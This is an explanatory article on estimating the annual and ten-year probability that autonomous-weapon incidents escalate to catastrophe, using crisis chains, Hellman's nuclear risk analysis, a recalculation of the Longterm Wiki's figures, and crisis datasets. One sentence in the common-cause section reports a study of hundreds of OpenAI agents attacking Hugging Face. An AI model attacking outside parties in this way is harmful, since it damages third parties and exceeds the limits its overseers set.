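# Estimating the annual and ten-year probability of catastrophic escalation from autonomous-weapon crises

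## What an annual escalation probability measures

An annual escalation probability is the chance that at least one clash grows into a catastrophe within a given year. For autonomous weapons, the relevant clashes are those that start or get worse because machines attacked targets that no person had individually approved. An analyst may define a catastrophe as at least a certain number of deaths or as the first use of a nuclear weapon, and the probability means little unless the analyst states the definition. The ten-year probability is the chance of at least one such escalation within a decade.

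Forecasts of this kind distinguish incidents from crises. An incident is an ambiguous event, such as a false alarm or an unexpected engagement, that one side could read as an attack. A crisis is a period of heightened tension between states, when incidents are more frequent or more dangerous. For example, a drone that strays over a border may bring a diplomatic note in a quiet month but missiles in the week after a bombing. Researchers developed most of the methods for an older problem, inadvertent nuclear war, which neither government sets out to start.

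### Autonomous weapons and their present use

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. A person still launches it and usually sets where it may operate and what kind of object it may attack, but nobody approves the individual strike. Diplomats use similar wording. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the common characterization as systems that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention after activation.

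Governments have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. Since 2017, a group of governmental experts has led the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2025, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the definition, while most states wanted to remove it, partly because it could exempt weapons that injure people or damage objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets. They warned that if identification were not required, the talks might extend to guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and others replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Bruun and colleagues attribute these disagreements to states' interest in how many of their own weapons a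 future agreement would cover.

The dispute over what counts as an autonomous weapon also affects forecasts. If guided missiles count, there are decades of experience and a long list of incidents to draw on, but if only systems with all three functions count, the history is short and may include almost no incidents. Two analysts who expect the same events can therefore publish different probabilities because they use different definitions.

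SIPRI (2026), in the summary of its yearbook, lists autonomous weapon systems among the means "now being routinely used in armed conflicts", alongside targeting assisted by artificial intelligence (AI), drone swarms and cyber operations. This statement establishes that use was common in 2025, but a forecaster also needs to know how many engagements there were and in how many a machine, not an operator, made the final choice. The statement gives neither number. Most of the year's fighting was within states, between governments and armed groups, where a misread engagement is less likely to set two national armies against each other. But the fighting between states included clashes between India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons.

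The rules may also change during any ten-year forecast period. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 6 to call on the expert group to complete the elements of an agreement. Russia and the United States voted against. The group's mandate ends in 2026, and a review conference in November is due to decide what happens next.

### How speed could turn an incident into a war

The best-known argument for a link between autonomous weapons and catastrophe concerns speed. Suppose two rival navies patrol a strait with armed drones. One drone misclassifies a sharp turn by an opposing drone as the start of an attack and fires. The other side's defences return fire within a second or two and pass the attacker's position to nearby units, which also fire. An officer on shore needs minutes to learn what happened, judge whether the first shot was a mistake and order a halt. By then each side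 has losses to respond to, whatever caused the first shot.

The danger of escalation grows when two fast autonomous weapons react to each other, because nobody has tested them together. Each navy tests its software against its own guess at the opponent's behaviour, and neither will share its code for a joint trial. Rules that look cautious on each side separately, such as returning fire only when fired upon, can then sustain an exchange that neither government wanted. Speed alone does not produce this outcome, because a single fast weapon that malfunctions does limited damage and its owner can apologise.

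The defence analyst Paul Scharre calls the result a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped make American share prices plunge and then mostly recover within about half an hour. A flash war would be harder to stop, because no third party can halt two opposing armies the way a stock exchange can suspend trading for everyone at once.

Time matters because people have used it to correct errors. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI (2025) recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who chose not to report what turned out to be a false nuclear alarm. They argue that fast, AI-driven warfare could leave leaders less time to decide and make misperception and overreaction more likely. They also set out the usual division of escalation into deliberate (a state intends it), inadvertent (a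 state crosses a rival's threshold without foreseeing the effect) and accidental (the cause is a mistaken or unauthorized act). The clash in the strait could begin with an accidental first shot, continue with an inadvertent blow to something the rival values highly, and lead to a deliberate strike by a government that believes a larger attack is coming, so a model restricted to accidents would leave out most of the sequence.

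The argument is weakest at the step from the first exchange to catastrophe. Drones can begin a battle in seconds, but a war with mass casualties normally requires further decisions by people. Just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that they intend to keep human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The time people have to decide depends on the country. Russia and the United States keep forces that they can launch within minutes, on warning of an attack. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which adds a delay. Applying one escalation probability to every pair of rivals would hide this difference.

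Human control is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds if people act on information supplied by machines. Chernavskikh and Palayer point to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output uncritically, and to the difficulty of checking an opaque recommendation under time pressure. They add that conventional and nuclear forces often share bases, satellites and command links, so a strike on one can look like a strike on the other. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar, and the 2024 Russian nuclear doctrine explicitly includes drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead Russia to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond to the strikes with a nuclear weapon, but they show that a drone attack can reach the systems on which nuclear deterrence depends.

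Governments see both dangers and benefits in military AI. In 2025 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, reported on 49 submissions, 31 of them from states, about military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. According to Bruun and colleagues' summary of the report, the dangers included miscalculation, unintended escalation and less time for targeting decisions. The benefits included better precision and a lower probability of error than humans have. These are opinions, not measurements, but they can all be true. If machines make half as many mistakes as people, but each mistake is twice as likely to start a war, the overall danger doesn't change.

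Autonomous weapons could also lead to catastrophe in ways that don't depend on speed. Better autonomous sensors and strike weapons could help a state find an enemy's mobile missiles or submarines, and an enemy that fears losing them may fire first. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect the key retaliatory forces of technologically advanced nuclear states to remain survivable in the near term, but see more danger for smaller arsenals. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that the deaths of a country's own soldiers make endless war politically infeasible, so armies that replace soldiers with machines will fight more often, even if the machines kill fewer civilians. In a forecast, this political effect would change the number of crises per year, whereas speed would change the chance that an incident escalates. A model that holds the number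 of crises fixed therefore omits the political effect.

### Why analysts model the probability

Analysts cannot estimate the annual probability of catastrophic escalation by counting past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. Millions of people drive every year under similar conditions, but autonomous weapons have been in routine use for only a few years and have not yet caused a catastrophic war. Dividing zero wars by those few years gives an annual probability of zero, which no one should believe. If the true annual probability were 5% and each year were independent of the others, five years without a catastrophe would still occur 77% of the time (0.95^5). At 1%, they would occur 95% of the time, so five such years do little to show which figure is right. The weapons also change quickly, so the record of one generation is an uncertain guide to the next.

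Analysts divide the path to catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each. They can base some estimates on records of past crises and of the false alarms and dangerous encounters that armed forces report, but for other steps they have only experiments, war games or expert judgement. The resulting figure is a degree of belief that a catastrophe will occur in a given year, and its reliability is limited by the choice of steps and the estimates for each.

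The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work about AI and the long-term future, publishes one such estimate of the chance of catastrophic escalation, 1–5% a year and 10–40% over a decade. Anthropic's language model Claude writes all of the wiki's pages. The project's creator describes it as early, experimental and partly personal, and warns that a percentage without a citation may well be Claude's guess. The figures are therefore not evidence of how large the danger is. They are useful as an example because the wiki shows the mathematical model that produced them, so readers can check its inputs and arithmetic.

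### Rates, probabilities and conditions

Much confusion about such estimates comes from mixing up similar quantities, such as rates and probabilities. A rate is the expected number of events per year, so if rival forces average six incidents a year, the rate is 6. A probability cannot exceed 1, so treating that rate as a probability would give an impossible 600% chance of an incident. The same error is harder to notice when the rate is 0.6, because 60% is a possible probability.

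A conditional probability is the chance of one event given that another has happened. Suppose that a crisis breaks out in one year out of four, never more than one in a year, and that 4% of crises end in catastrophe. The 4% is conditional on a crisis. The unconditional annual probability is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01, or 1%, provided that catastrophes do not arise outside crises. If they can, the full expression is

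P(catastrophe) = P(crisis) × P(catastrophe | crisis) + P(no crisis) × P(catastrophe | no crisis),

where the vertical bar means "given". Someone who quotes the 4% as the danger in an average year overstates it fourfold. In the middle of a crisis, though, 4% is the relevant number and 1% is far too low.

The phrase "escalation from autonomous weapons" can mislead in a similar way, because it could refer either to wars that involve the weapons or to the risk of war that they add. Suppose the annual probability of a catastrophic war would be 1.0% if armies had no autonomous weapons and is 1.3% now that they have them. The weapons might be used in nearly all of these wars simply because both armies own them. The estimate for wars involving the weapons would then be around 1.3%, while the estimate of the risk they add would be 0.3 percentage points. A government deciding whether to restrict the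 weapons needs the estimate of added risk.

### The chance of at least one event

An annual probability has to cover every occasion in the year on which things could go wrong. Call each occasion a trial, let there be n of them, and let p be the chance that any one ends in catastrophe. It is easiest to work out first the chance that nothing happens. One trial passes safely with probability 1 − p. If the outcome of one trial says nothing about the outcome of another, all n pass safely with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. Whatever remains is the chance of at least one catastrophe:

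P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If four incidents occur in a year, each with an independent 0.5% chance of escalating to catastrophe, the chance that none does is 0.995^4 = 0.9801, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1.99%. Adding the four chances gives 2%, a good approximation because the probabilities are small. With larger probabilities, addition greatly overstates the risk. Ten incidents at 10% each add up to 100%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 65%.

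The formula also converts a rate into a probability. If a year is split into n short intervals, each with a small chance p of an event, and the expected yearly total is fixed at λ, then p = λ/n. As n grows, the chance of no event in the year, (1 − λ/n)^n, approaches e^(−λ), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one event therefore approaches 1 − e^(−λ).

| Expected events per year (rate) | Chance of at least one in the year |
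|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 6 | 99.8% |

If catastrophes are rare, their annual rate and annual probability are nearly equal. The two differ for incidents, which are more frequent, so a model that starts from six incidents a year has to use that count when it calculates the risk of escalation. If it uses the 99.8% probability of at least one incident instead, it counts about one chance of escalation a year rather than six.

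Both versions of the formula multiply the probabilities of safe outcomes, which assumes that incidents are independent. In reality, one incident can make the next safer or more dangerous. After a near miss, two governments may open a hotline and restrict their drones, which reduces the danger, or they may put their forces on alert and shorten the time allowed for a reply, which increases it.

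## Writing the chain of events and multiplying it out

A crisis chain is an ordered list of the steps that lead from an initiating event to a catastrophe. The analyst estimates the probability of each step on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened, and then multiplies the estimates. For a chain of three steps, A, B and C, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

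The rule holds whether or not the steps influence each other, because the conditional probabilities already include that influence. Mistakes come from the numbers people put into it. If C is a decision to strike back, its probability has to describe a government that has just lost a ship, not a government on an ordinary day. A chain can also begin with a rate, such as six incidents a year. The product, λ, is then the expected number of catastrophes per year, and the analyst converts it into an annual probability with 1 − e^(−λ).

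Chains are useful because the early steps towards a catastrophe have often happened even when the last one never has. The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, illustrates this with the crash of a Concorde supersonic airliner in July 2000. A tyre struck debris on the runway and burst, rupturing a fuel tank. The leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. No Concorde had crashed before, so a count of past crashes would have put the risk at zero. But Concorde tyres had failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. Engineers could have measured how often those two steps happened before the accident and estimated the other two from fires on other aircraft.

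### Fixing the outcome, the actors and the conditions

It is best to write the end of the chain first. If the catastrophe is a clash that kills at least 100,000 people, a chain that stops when two navies exchange strikes is too short, because such an exchange can end with a few hundred dead. If the catastrophe is the first use of a nuclear weapon, the last step is a decision by a nuclear-armed government or commander, and the number of deaths before it doesn't matter. In his chapter, Hellman uses "nuclear war" and "full-scale nuclear war" interchangeably for simplicity, although he notes that a nuclear war could stay limited. But he never writes of "the probability of a nuclear war" without giving a period, such as a year.

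The steps in the chain depend on the actors. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, point out that Chinese pressure on Philippine vessels near Second Thomas Shoal could trigger the defence treaty between the Philippines and the United States. A chain from that shoal to a war between great powers needs a step in which the ally joins, but a chain for a war between India and Pakistan does not. The wording of that step also affects its probability. Kempkey and colleagues cite research finding that allies acted on 23–30% of all treaty obligations but on about 75% of specific military commitments, so two analysts who agree on the facts could give "the ally joins" probabilities that differ about threefold, depending on which kind of commitment they mean.

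Deployment conditions include how many weapons are in the field, where they may operate, whether they may return fire without approval and how many run the same software. They also include the political situation. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) estimated that the world ran a serious risk of nuclear war about once every fifteen years before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and once a year during the war. Forecasts for "a typical year" and "a year like 2022" would therefore start from rates that differ by a factor of about fifteen.

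With these choices made, an analyst could ask for the chance that, in 2027, a clash between two named countries, begun or worsened by armed drones that may return fire without approval in a particular strait, kills at least 100,000 people within twelve months. One chain would be:

1. A drone attacks a vessel that no person has approved as a target.
2. The other navy believes that the attack was deliberate.
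3. That navy strikes back.
4. The drone's owner answers with a larger strike.
5. The fighting spreads beyond the strait.
6. Deaths pass 100,000.

Each step is an event that an observer could date, and between most steps someone has a chance to stop. Splitting the chain into more steps can lower the estimated risk simply because the chain is longer. People who are unsure of a probability tend to write down something near 50%. Six steps at 50% multiply to 1.6%, while ten multiply to 0.1%. A single chain also covers only one route to catastrophe. The drone's owner might instead choose a larger war on purpose, without any misunderstanding. A fault tree, a diagram that joins causes by AND and OR, can combine several routes, but each route still needs the same care.

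### Hellman's chain for nuclear war

The best-known worked chain is in Hellman's *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), which he presented as the first on its subject. His *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), a handout for a Stanford course, explains the calculation without the mathematics. Hellman was working alone, so he limited the calculation to nuclear wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba.

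He started by counting the events that could have set off such a crisis, and found three in the fifty years from 1960 to 2010: the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threats in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the American plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. That is a rate of 6% a year. Only the missiles in Turkey led to a major crisis, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so he set the chance that an initiating event becomes a crisis at one third.

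No country has used a nuclear weapon against an opponent that could retaliate with one, so Hellman relied on judgement for the rest of the chain. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 at between one in three and even, while his adviser McGeorge Bundy put them at about 1%. Hellman discounted the low figure because Kennedy's advisers did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and gave little thought to the possibility of Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons on the island. He chose a range of 10–50% for the chance that a major crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same range for the chance that such use leads to full-scale war.

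| Step | Hellman's input | Result so far, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | 6% a year | 6% |
| Major crisis | one third | 2% |
| First use of a nuclear weapon | 10–50% | 0.2–1% |
| Full-scale nuclear war | 10–50% | 0.02–0.5% |

Hellman notes that multiplying probabilities is sometimes wrong, but that he can do it here because his are conditional. He got the range in each row by multiplying the lowest values together and the highest values together. In the bottom row, the high end is 25 times the low end, and all of that spread comes from the two steps for which he had no record.

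The number of initiating events does not affect the final result, because it cancels when the first two steps are multiplied (3/50 × 1/3 = 1/50). If a historian found six initiating events instead of three, their rate would double to 12% a year, the share that became crises would halve to one sixth, and the chance of a crisis would still be 2% a year. That 2% depends entirely on the count of one crisis in fifty years. In his later chapter, Hellman merges the two steps into a single rate of major crises, arguing that fewer inputs leave less room for error and unconscious bias. The separate step can still help a government that wants to prevent crises, since it shows what kind of action tends to start them.

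Hellman's last two steps may overlap. Kennedy spoke of "war", not of the first use of a nuclear weapon, and Hellman thinks he may well have meant full-scale nuclear war. If so, the 10–50% range already covers every step from crisis to catastrophe, and multiplying by another 10–50% discounts the risk twice. The annual probability would then be 0.2–1%, not 0.02–0.5%. Hellman saw this but kept the extra step to avoid seeming alarmist. A forecaster who takes a probability from an interview or a survey therefore has to find out which event the speaker meant before adding another step.

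Hellman's accounts of his 2008 paper differ on the range for first nuclear use. His later chapter gives it as 1–50%, but the handout gives 10–50%, as does Blackman (2009), *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think*, a Stanford news article. The narrower range also fits Hellman's early summary of the result, which compared the danger from nuclear deterrence to having at least 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants around one's home. At the handout's design limit of one catastrophic failure per million years of operation, that many plants correspond to a risk of 0.02–0.5% a year. With 1% as the lower end of the range, the comparison would have started at 20 plants.

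Hellman has since come to prefer a cruder method for a first estimate. *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (Hellman, 2020) argues that a 10% annual chance of full-scale nuclear war is almost surely too high and 0.1% seems too low, which leaves around 1%. He credits the idea to James Scouras of Johns Hopkins University, who warned him that analysts would need great care to keep their biases out of a detailed risk analysis. The 1% figure is higher than anything in the bottom row of the table partly because the chain counts only crises over Cuba, which is why Hellman describes the chain's result as a lower bound. A chain for one pair of countries and one kind of drone is likewise a lower bound on the total danger.

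### Two models without numbers

Kempkey and colleagues study how smaller conflicts, such as civil wars and proxy wars, could lead great powers to fight each other as military AI spreads. Their Model A follows a single conflict through a series of steps:

P(great-power war | smaller conflict) = conflict rate × involvement rate × escalation rate × (1 − de-escalation rate).

The involvement rate is the chance that great powers join in on opposing sides, for example by sending arms or advisers. The escalation rate is the chance that their involvement leads to a direct confrontation. The last factor is the chance that nobody defuses the confrontation.

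The formula mixes two different quantities. Its left side is a probability for a conflict that has already begun, but its right side includes the rate at which such conflicts occur, so the product is the expected number of great-power wars per year. An analyst who wants to estimate the danger from one existing conflict has to leave that rate out.

Model B covers damage that smaller conflicts do to relations between great powers in general:

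P(great-power war | smaller conflicts) = instability effect × baseline crisis rate × chance that a crisis becomes a war.

The instability effect is a multiplier, and a value of 1 means that the smaller conflicts make no difference. As an invented example, suppose great powers would have one crisis every ten years without these conflicts, and 5% of crises became wars. The baseline probability of war would be 0.5% a year. A multiplier of 1.2 would raise it to 0.6%, so the smaller conflicts would add 0.1 percentage points. Model B matters because many small conflicts can gradually reduce trust or speed up an arms race, even if none of them is likely to spread. Autonomous weapons appear in both models. They could fire on a great power's forces by mistake in a proxy war, and testing them in a proxy war can also prompt rivals to build more.

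Kempkey and colleagues decline to put numbers on the factors and judge only the direction of change. For example, they consider it "somewhat likely" that the escalation rate will rise in the near term, but warn readers not to infer that the rise will be large. They also hold that analysts should estimate the factors for particular pairs or groups of states. About 5% of pairs account for a disproportionate share of wars, so an average over all pairs would fit few of them. They use the phrase "false precision" only in a separate part of their paper, on losing control of advanced AI, for which they write no formula.

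Their historical material shows how hard it would be to estimate the numbers. They cite a study of 58 cases in which a great power had committed itself to defending an ally. In 41.4% of them, the commitment failed to prevent the opponent from escalating. The escalation rate requires a narrower figure, the chance of a direct fight between two great powers. They also note that dozens of proxy wars during the Cold War produced no direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They think the pressure to escalate was high and de-escalation nearly always worked. If so, a small change in how often de-escalation succeeds has a large effect on the risk. A drop from 99% to 98% raises the last factor in Model A from 1% to 2%, which doubles the risk.

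Kempkey and colleagues also suspect that escalation is less likely when great powers are more involved, because a deeply involved power takes more trouble to keep its role deniable. Such a link can make it wrong to multiply the average rates. For example, there might be two equally common kinds of conflict. In one, great powers get involved 80% of the time and 5% of those cases escalate. In the other, they get involved 20% of the time and 25% of those cases escalate. The correct chance of involvement followed by escalation is the average of 4% and 5%, or 4.5%. Someone who first averages the involvement rates (50%) and the escalation rates (15%) and then multiplies gets 7.5%. The 15% is the wrong rate to use because it is an average over all conflicts. The chain needs the escalation rate among conflicts that great powers have joined, which is 9%.

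The two models have no numbers, so a government cannot use them to judge whether the danger is closer to 0.01% or 10% a year. They do include the chance that people stop the escalation after it has begun, a factor that is easy to forget.

### Recalculating the Longterm Wiki's annual figure

The Longterm Wiki, whose published estimate is 1–5% a year, puts a number on every step. Its chain starts with an incident, followed by misinterpretation, retaliation, counterstrike and a spiral of further strikes. The table below multiplies these numbers and applies the result to 25 incidents a year, the rate used for one of the wiki's annual figures.

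| Step | Chance, given the step before | Chance per incident so far | Expected number per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | 0.50 | 50% | 12.5 |
| Retaliation | 0.75 | 37.5% | 9.4 |
| Counterstrike | 0.80 | 30% | 7.5 |
| Spiral | 0.65 | 19.5% | 4.9 |

Each incident thus has a 19.5% chance of escalating to catastrophe. If the 25 incidents are independent, the chance that none of them does is 0.805^25, or 0.4%, and the chance that at least one does is 99.6%. The wiki's figure for the same case is 4.2%. Rounding cannot explain the gap, since the risk from a single incident is more than four times the wiki's annual figure. At 19.5% per incident, an annual risk of 4.2% would require about 0.22 incidents a year, or one every four and a half years.

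For 25 independent incidents to produce the wiki's printed result of 4.2%, each must have a chance of about 0.17%. Dividing 0.17% by 19.5% gives roughly 0.9%, so the printed result requires another factor of about that size, which the wiki doesn't state. The wiki prints four annual figures, and each requires a missing factor of between about 0.7% and 0.9%. Because these four factors are so close together, the wiki more likely omitted a single quantity than made four separate mistakes.

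The omitted quantity could be a last step in the chain, the probability that a spiral of strikes grows into a catastrophe. A factor of 0.9% would mean that about one spiral in 110 does. The quantity could also be de-escalation, which Model A includes and the chain lacks. Governments would then have to halt about 99% of spirals. Or somebody may have scaled the results down to a range that looked reasonable, in which case the four steps do not produce the estimate. The evidence needed is deaths in past wars for the first explanation, the outcomes of past crises for the second, and the grounds for thinking the range reasonable for the third.

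The missing factor affects the answer more than any of the printed inputs. The annual probability would be 0.5% if the factor were 0.1%, and 22% if it were 5%. Raising the chance of misinterpretation from 0.50 to its maximum of 1 would only double the risk per incident. Whether retaliation is 0.70 or 0.80 matters much less than the value of the missing factor.

### Correlation between incidents

The wiki gives correlation between incidents as a reason for the low annual figures. Correlation does lower the chance of at least one catastrophe. Incidents in the same year involve the same leaders, weapons and political climate, so if one ends peacefully, the others probably will too, and if one escalates, others might have escalated too. The 25 incidents are therefore fewer than 25 separate chances for a catastrophe.

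But correlation can't lower the annual probability below that of a single incident. If every year has at least one incident, and the first has a 19.5% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance for the year is at least 19.5%, whatever happens in the other 24 incidents. The annual probability is exactly 19.5% if the incidents are perfectly correlated, so that either all 25 escalate or none do, and 99.6% if they are independent. Weaker positive correlation gives a figure between these two, so 4.2% is too low under these assumptions.

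The annual probability of catastrophe can fall to 4.2% if most years have no incidents. If each year with incidents has a 19.5% chance of catastrophe, at most 21.5% of years could have them (0.042 / 0.195). Those years would need about 116 incidents each to keep the average at 25 a year, and the chance would stay at 19.5% only if the outcomes of all 116 were perfectly correlated. If they were independent, a catastrophe in such a year would be practically certain, so only 4.2% of years could have incidents, with nearly 600 in each.

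The one other way to resolve the conflict is to read 19.5% as an average over all incidents, not as the chance for each. For example, a century could have 96 years with five harmless incidents each and four crisis years with 505 incidents each, where every crisis-year incident has a 24% chance of catastrophe. The average would still be 25 incidents a year and about 19.5% per incident, but only about 4% of years would bring a catastrophe. These numbers are absurd, but it is sound to assume that incidents are more frequent and more dangerous in a crisis than in quiet times. A model that relies on this assumption needs one incident rate and one escalation probability for crises, and another pair for quiet times. The wiki's chain has one escalation probability for all incidents, so either it lacks a step or most years have no incidents.

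### Shared software and common-cause failure

Shared software can make the mistakes of autonomous weapons more correlated than those of human crews. Two tired officers on different ships may make different mistakes, but a thousand drones with the same software will tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. Engineers call it common-cause failure when one cause makes several parts fail together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a related category for power stations with several reactors, "common-cause initiators", which are events, such as earthquakes, that challenge all the reactors on a site at the same time. For a fleet of drones, the common cause could be a faulty update, an unfamiliar type of enemy aircraft or a trick that an opponent has discovered. Outside the military, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk,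 Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by hundreds of OpenAI's agents running in separate computing environments. Greenblatt attributes most of the activity to a single model, but the agents also exchanged messages, so shared software was not the only link between them.

Common causes of failure do the most harm to safeguards that are meant to back each other up. Suppose a drone's targeting program mistakes a neutral ship for a hostile one in 1% of encounters, and a separate checking program also errs in 1% of encounters. If their errors are independent, both fail in one encounter out of 10,000. But if engineers trained both programs on the same images, and a tenth of each program's errors come from the same gap in those images, both fail in about 0.11% of encounters, eleven times as often. In a crisis chain, the chance that the check fails given that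 the targeting program has failed is then 11%, but an analyst who tested the two programs separately would have entered 1%.

When incidents are spread over a year, a common cause can instead lower the annual probability of catastrophe. Take 25 incidents with an average catastrophe risk of 0.2% each. If they are independent, the annual probability is 4.9%. Suppose instead that all the danger comes from one software flaw. There is a 1% chance that the fleet has the flaw, and if it does, each incident has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. The average risk per incident is still 0.2%, but the annual probability is only 1.0%, because the dangerous incidents are concentrated in the rare years when the fleet has the flaw. If a government learned that its fleet had the flaw and changed nothing, the probability for that year would be 99.6%.

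The analyst can handle this by putting the common cause at the start of the model. They calculate the risk with the flaw and without it, then weight each result by the probability of that case, as for years with and without a crisis. Treating the incidents as independent is more reasonable within each case, because the analyst has removed one of the main links between them. The same method works for the remaining links, such as the mood of the leaders involved.

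Shared software can also change the steps themselves. An owner can plausibly call it an accident when one drone fires by mistake, but if the same fault makes forty drones fire in the same minute, the opponent sees something that looks very much like a planned attack, and the owner's apology is harder to believe. An estimate based on isolated malfunctions would miss the increase in both the chance of misinterpretation and the damage that the opponent feels bound to answer.

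### Checks that expose a missing step

Multiplication alone revealed the gap in the wiki's model, and anyone can repeat the check with the inputs for every step, the number of incidents a year and the printed result. If the printed result differs from the product, dividing one by the other gives the factor that would reconcile them. A factor that stays nearly constant across scenarios suggests an omitted step, while one that varies unpredictably suggests arithmetic errors.

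Setting every conditional probability to 1 shows whether a chain reaches the outcome it is meant to estimate. In the wiki's model, 25 incidents then lead to 25 spirals of strikes, but those spirals may or may not cause mass deaths, so the chain stops too early. Hellman's chain ends in full-scale nuclear war, which is the outcome he set out to estimate. His chain still needs to be checked for a step that an earlier probability may already include, which requires going back to what Kennedy was asked or had in mind.

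The expected numbers in the middle of the chain are often more revealing than the final probability. No one can check a 4.2% annual risk of catastrophe against experience, but the wiki's inputs also imply more than nine retaliations, seven or eight counterstrikes and nearly five spirals of strikes every year. Governments could not keep all of these secret. An analyst who cannot name such events for recent years should conclude that there are fewer than 25 incidents a year, that one of the early probabilities is too high, or that "incident" covers many minor events that nobody would mistake for an attack. Adding a small factor at the end of the chain would correct the annual figure but leave the earlier error in place.

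Analysts can also run the model on two cases that ought to give similar answers. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group that criticises how regulators use nuclear risk assessments, describes such a comparison in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2000). Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two power plants in Tennessee, have the same design and owner, but the original calculations made an accident at Watts Bar, the newer plant, about 13 times as likely as one at Sequoyah. Recalculation reduced the ratio to two, which shows that much of the original difference came from the calculations. For autonomous weapons, the equivalent would be two pairs of rival navies with similar drones, rules for opening fire and histories. If the model gives one pair ten times the risk of the other, the analyst should be able to identify the step that causes the difference and a fact about the navies that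 justifies it.

Comparing a model with experience can reveal failures that the model omits. The Union of Concerned Scientists cites the backup shutdown system in reactors designed by General Electric, which performed much less well in practice than the high reliability assigned to it in risk assessments. An armed force can make the same comparison for its drones by counting how often operators have tried to call off an attack and how often they succeeded. If a model assumes that a recall order works 99% of the time but it works only 90% of the time in exercises, failed recalls are ten times as common as assumed. The model may then need a separate step for jamming, a lost radio link or an operator's hesitation.

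## Estimating how often crises and incidents occur

To estimate how often crisis chains start, an analyst picks a kind of starting event, counts the cases in some past period and divides by the number of years. Picking the event is the hard part. The event Hellman uses, a major crisis over Cuba, happened once in fifty years, while missile-warning officers may examine suspicious signals several times a week.

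The incident rate must also count the same kind of event that the next probability in the estimate applies to. It is hard to think of one kind of event that fits both the Longterm Wiki's 25 incidents a year and its 50% chance of misinterpretation. The rate is believable for routine encounters between rival aircraft, while the 50% chance is believable for an unexplained attack during a crisis.

### Crises and disputes between states

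The International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project keeps the best-known list of crises. It counts a state as being in a foreign policy crisis when its top decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a high probability of military hostilities (Brecher and Wilkenfeld 2007, *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*). A clash between two drones that local commanders settle by radio would not count, even if it nearly escalated.

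The International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16* (2025) contains 512 international crises from 1918 to 2021, or 4.9 a year. It also contains 1,131 "crisis actors", the states involved in those crises, and counting actors instead of crises gives 10.9 a year. The project's file on pairs of states has one row for each pair in each year, so a confrontation that continues into a second year appears twice. Counting rows therefore overstates how often crises begin.

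Sometimes only one side believes it is in a crisis. Using an earlier version of the data, Hewitt and Wilkenfeld found 109 such cases between 1918 and 1994. Autonomous weapons could produce more, because a government may come under fire from a drone before the drone's owner knows anything has happened.

The Correlates of War project counts smaller events. Jones, Bremer and Singer (1996) define a militarized interstate dispute as a case in which one state explicitly directs a threat, display or use of military force short of war at another state's government, forces, property or territory. They found over 2,000 disputes between 1816 and 1992, or more than 11 a year. A dispute can contain many separate acts, and Gibler and Miller (2023) have built a dataset that lists each threat, display or use of force individually.

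The words "explicitly directed" could exclude some incidents involving autonomous weapons. If a drone fires on a foreign patrol boat by mistake and its owner apologises at once, a coder could reasonably leave the case out, even though a chain for accidental war starts with this kind of event. The data also predate the routine use of autonomous weapons, since the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* and Gibler and Miller's dataset both end in 2014.

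Experts disagree about which past events meet the rules. *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data* rechecked the disputes and recommended removing 373 of them, almost 15%. It found no source to support the original entry for 19 disputes. It also proposed major changes to another 34%, including changes to who took part and how hostile the dispute became. Removing 15% of the cases barely changes a worldwide rate, but it could greatly change the rate for one pair of countries, where a single dispute with a misidentified participant may be a fifth of the cases.

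Both projects cover all states, so an analyst cannot use their worldwide rates directly in a chain for two particular countries, or for nuclear-armed states in general. The analyst has to select the cases in which both sides had nuclear weapons at the time, which include the 1999 war between India and Pakistan but not their 1971 war. Few cases remain, so the estimate becomes much less certain.

### Military encounters and false alarms

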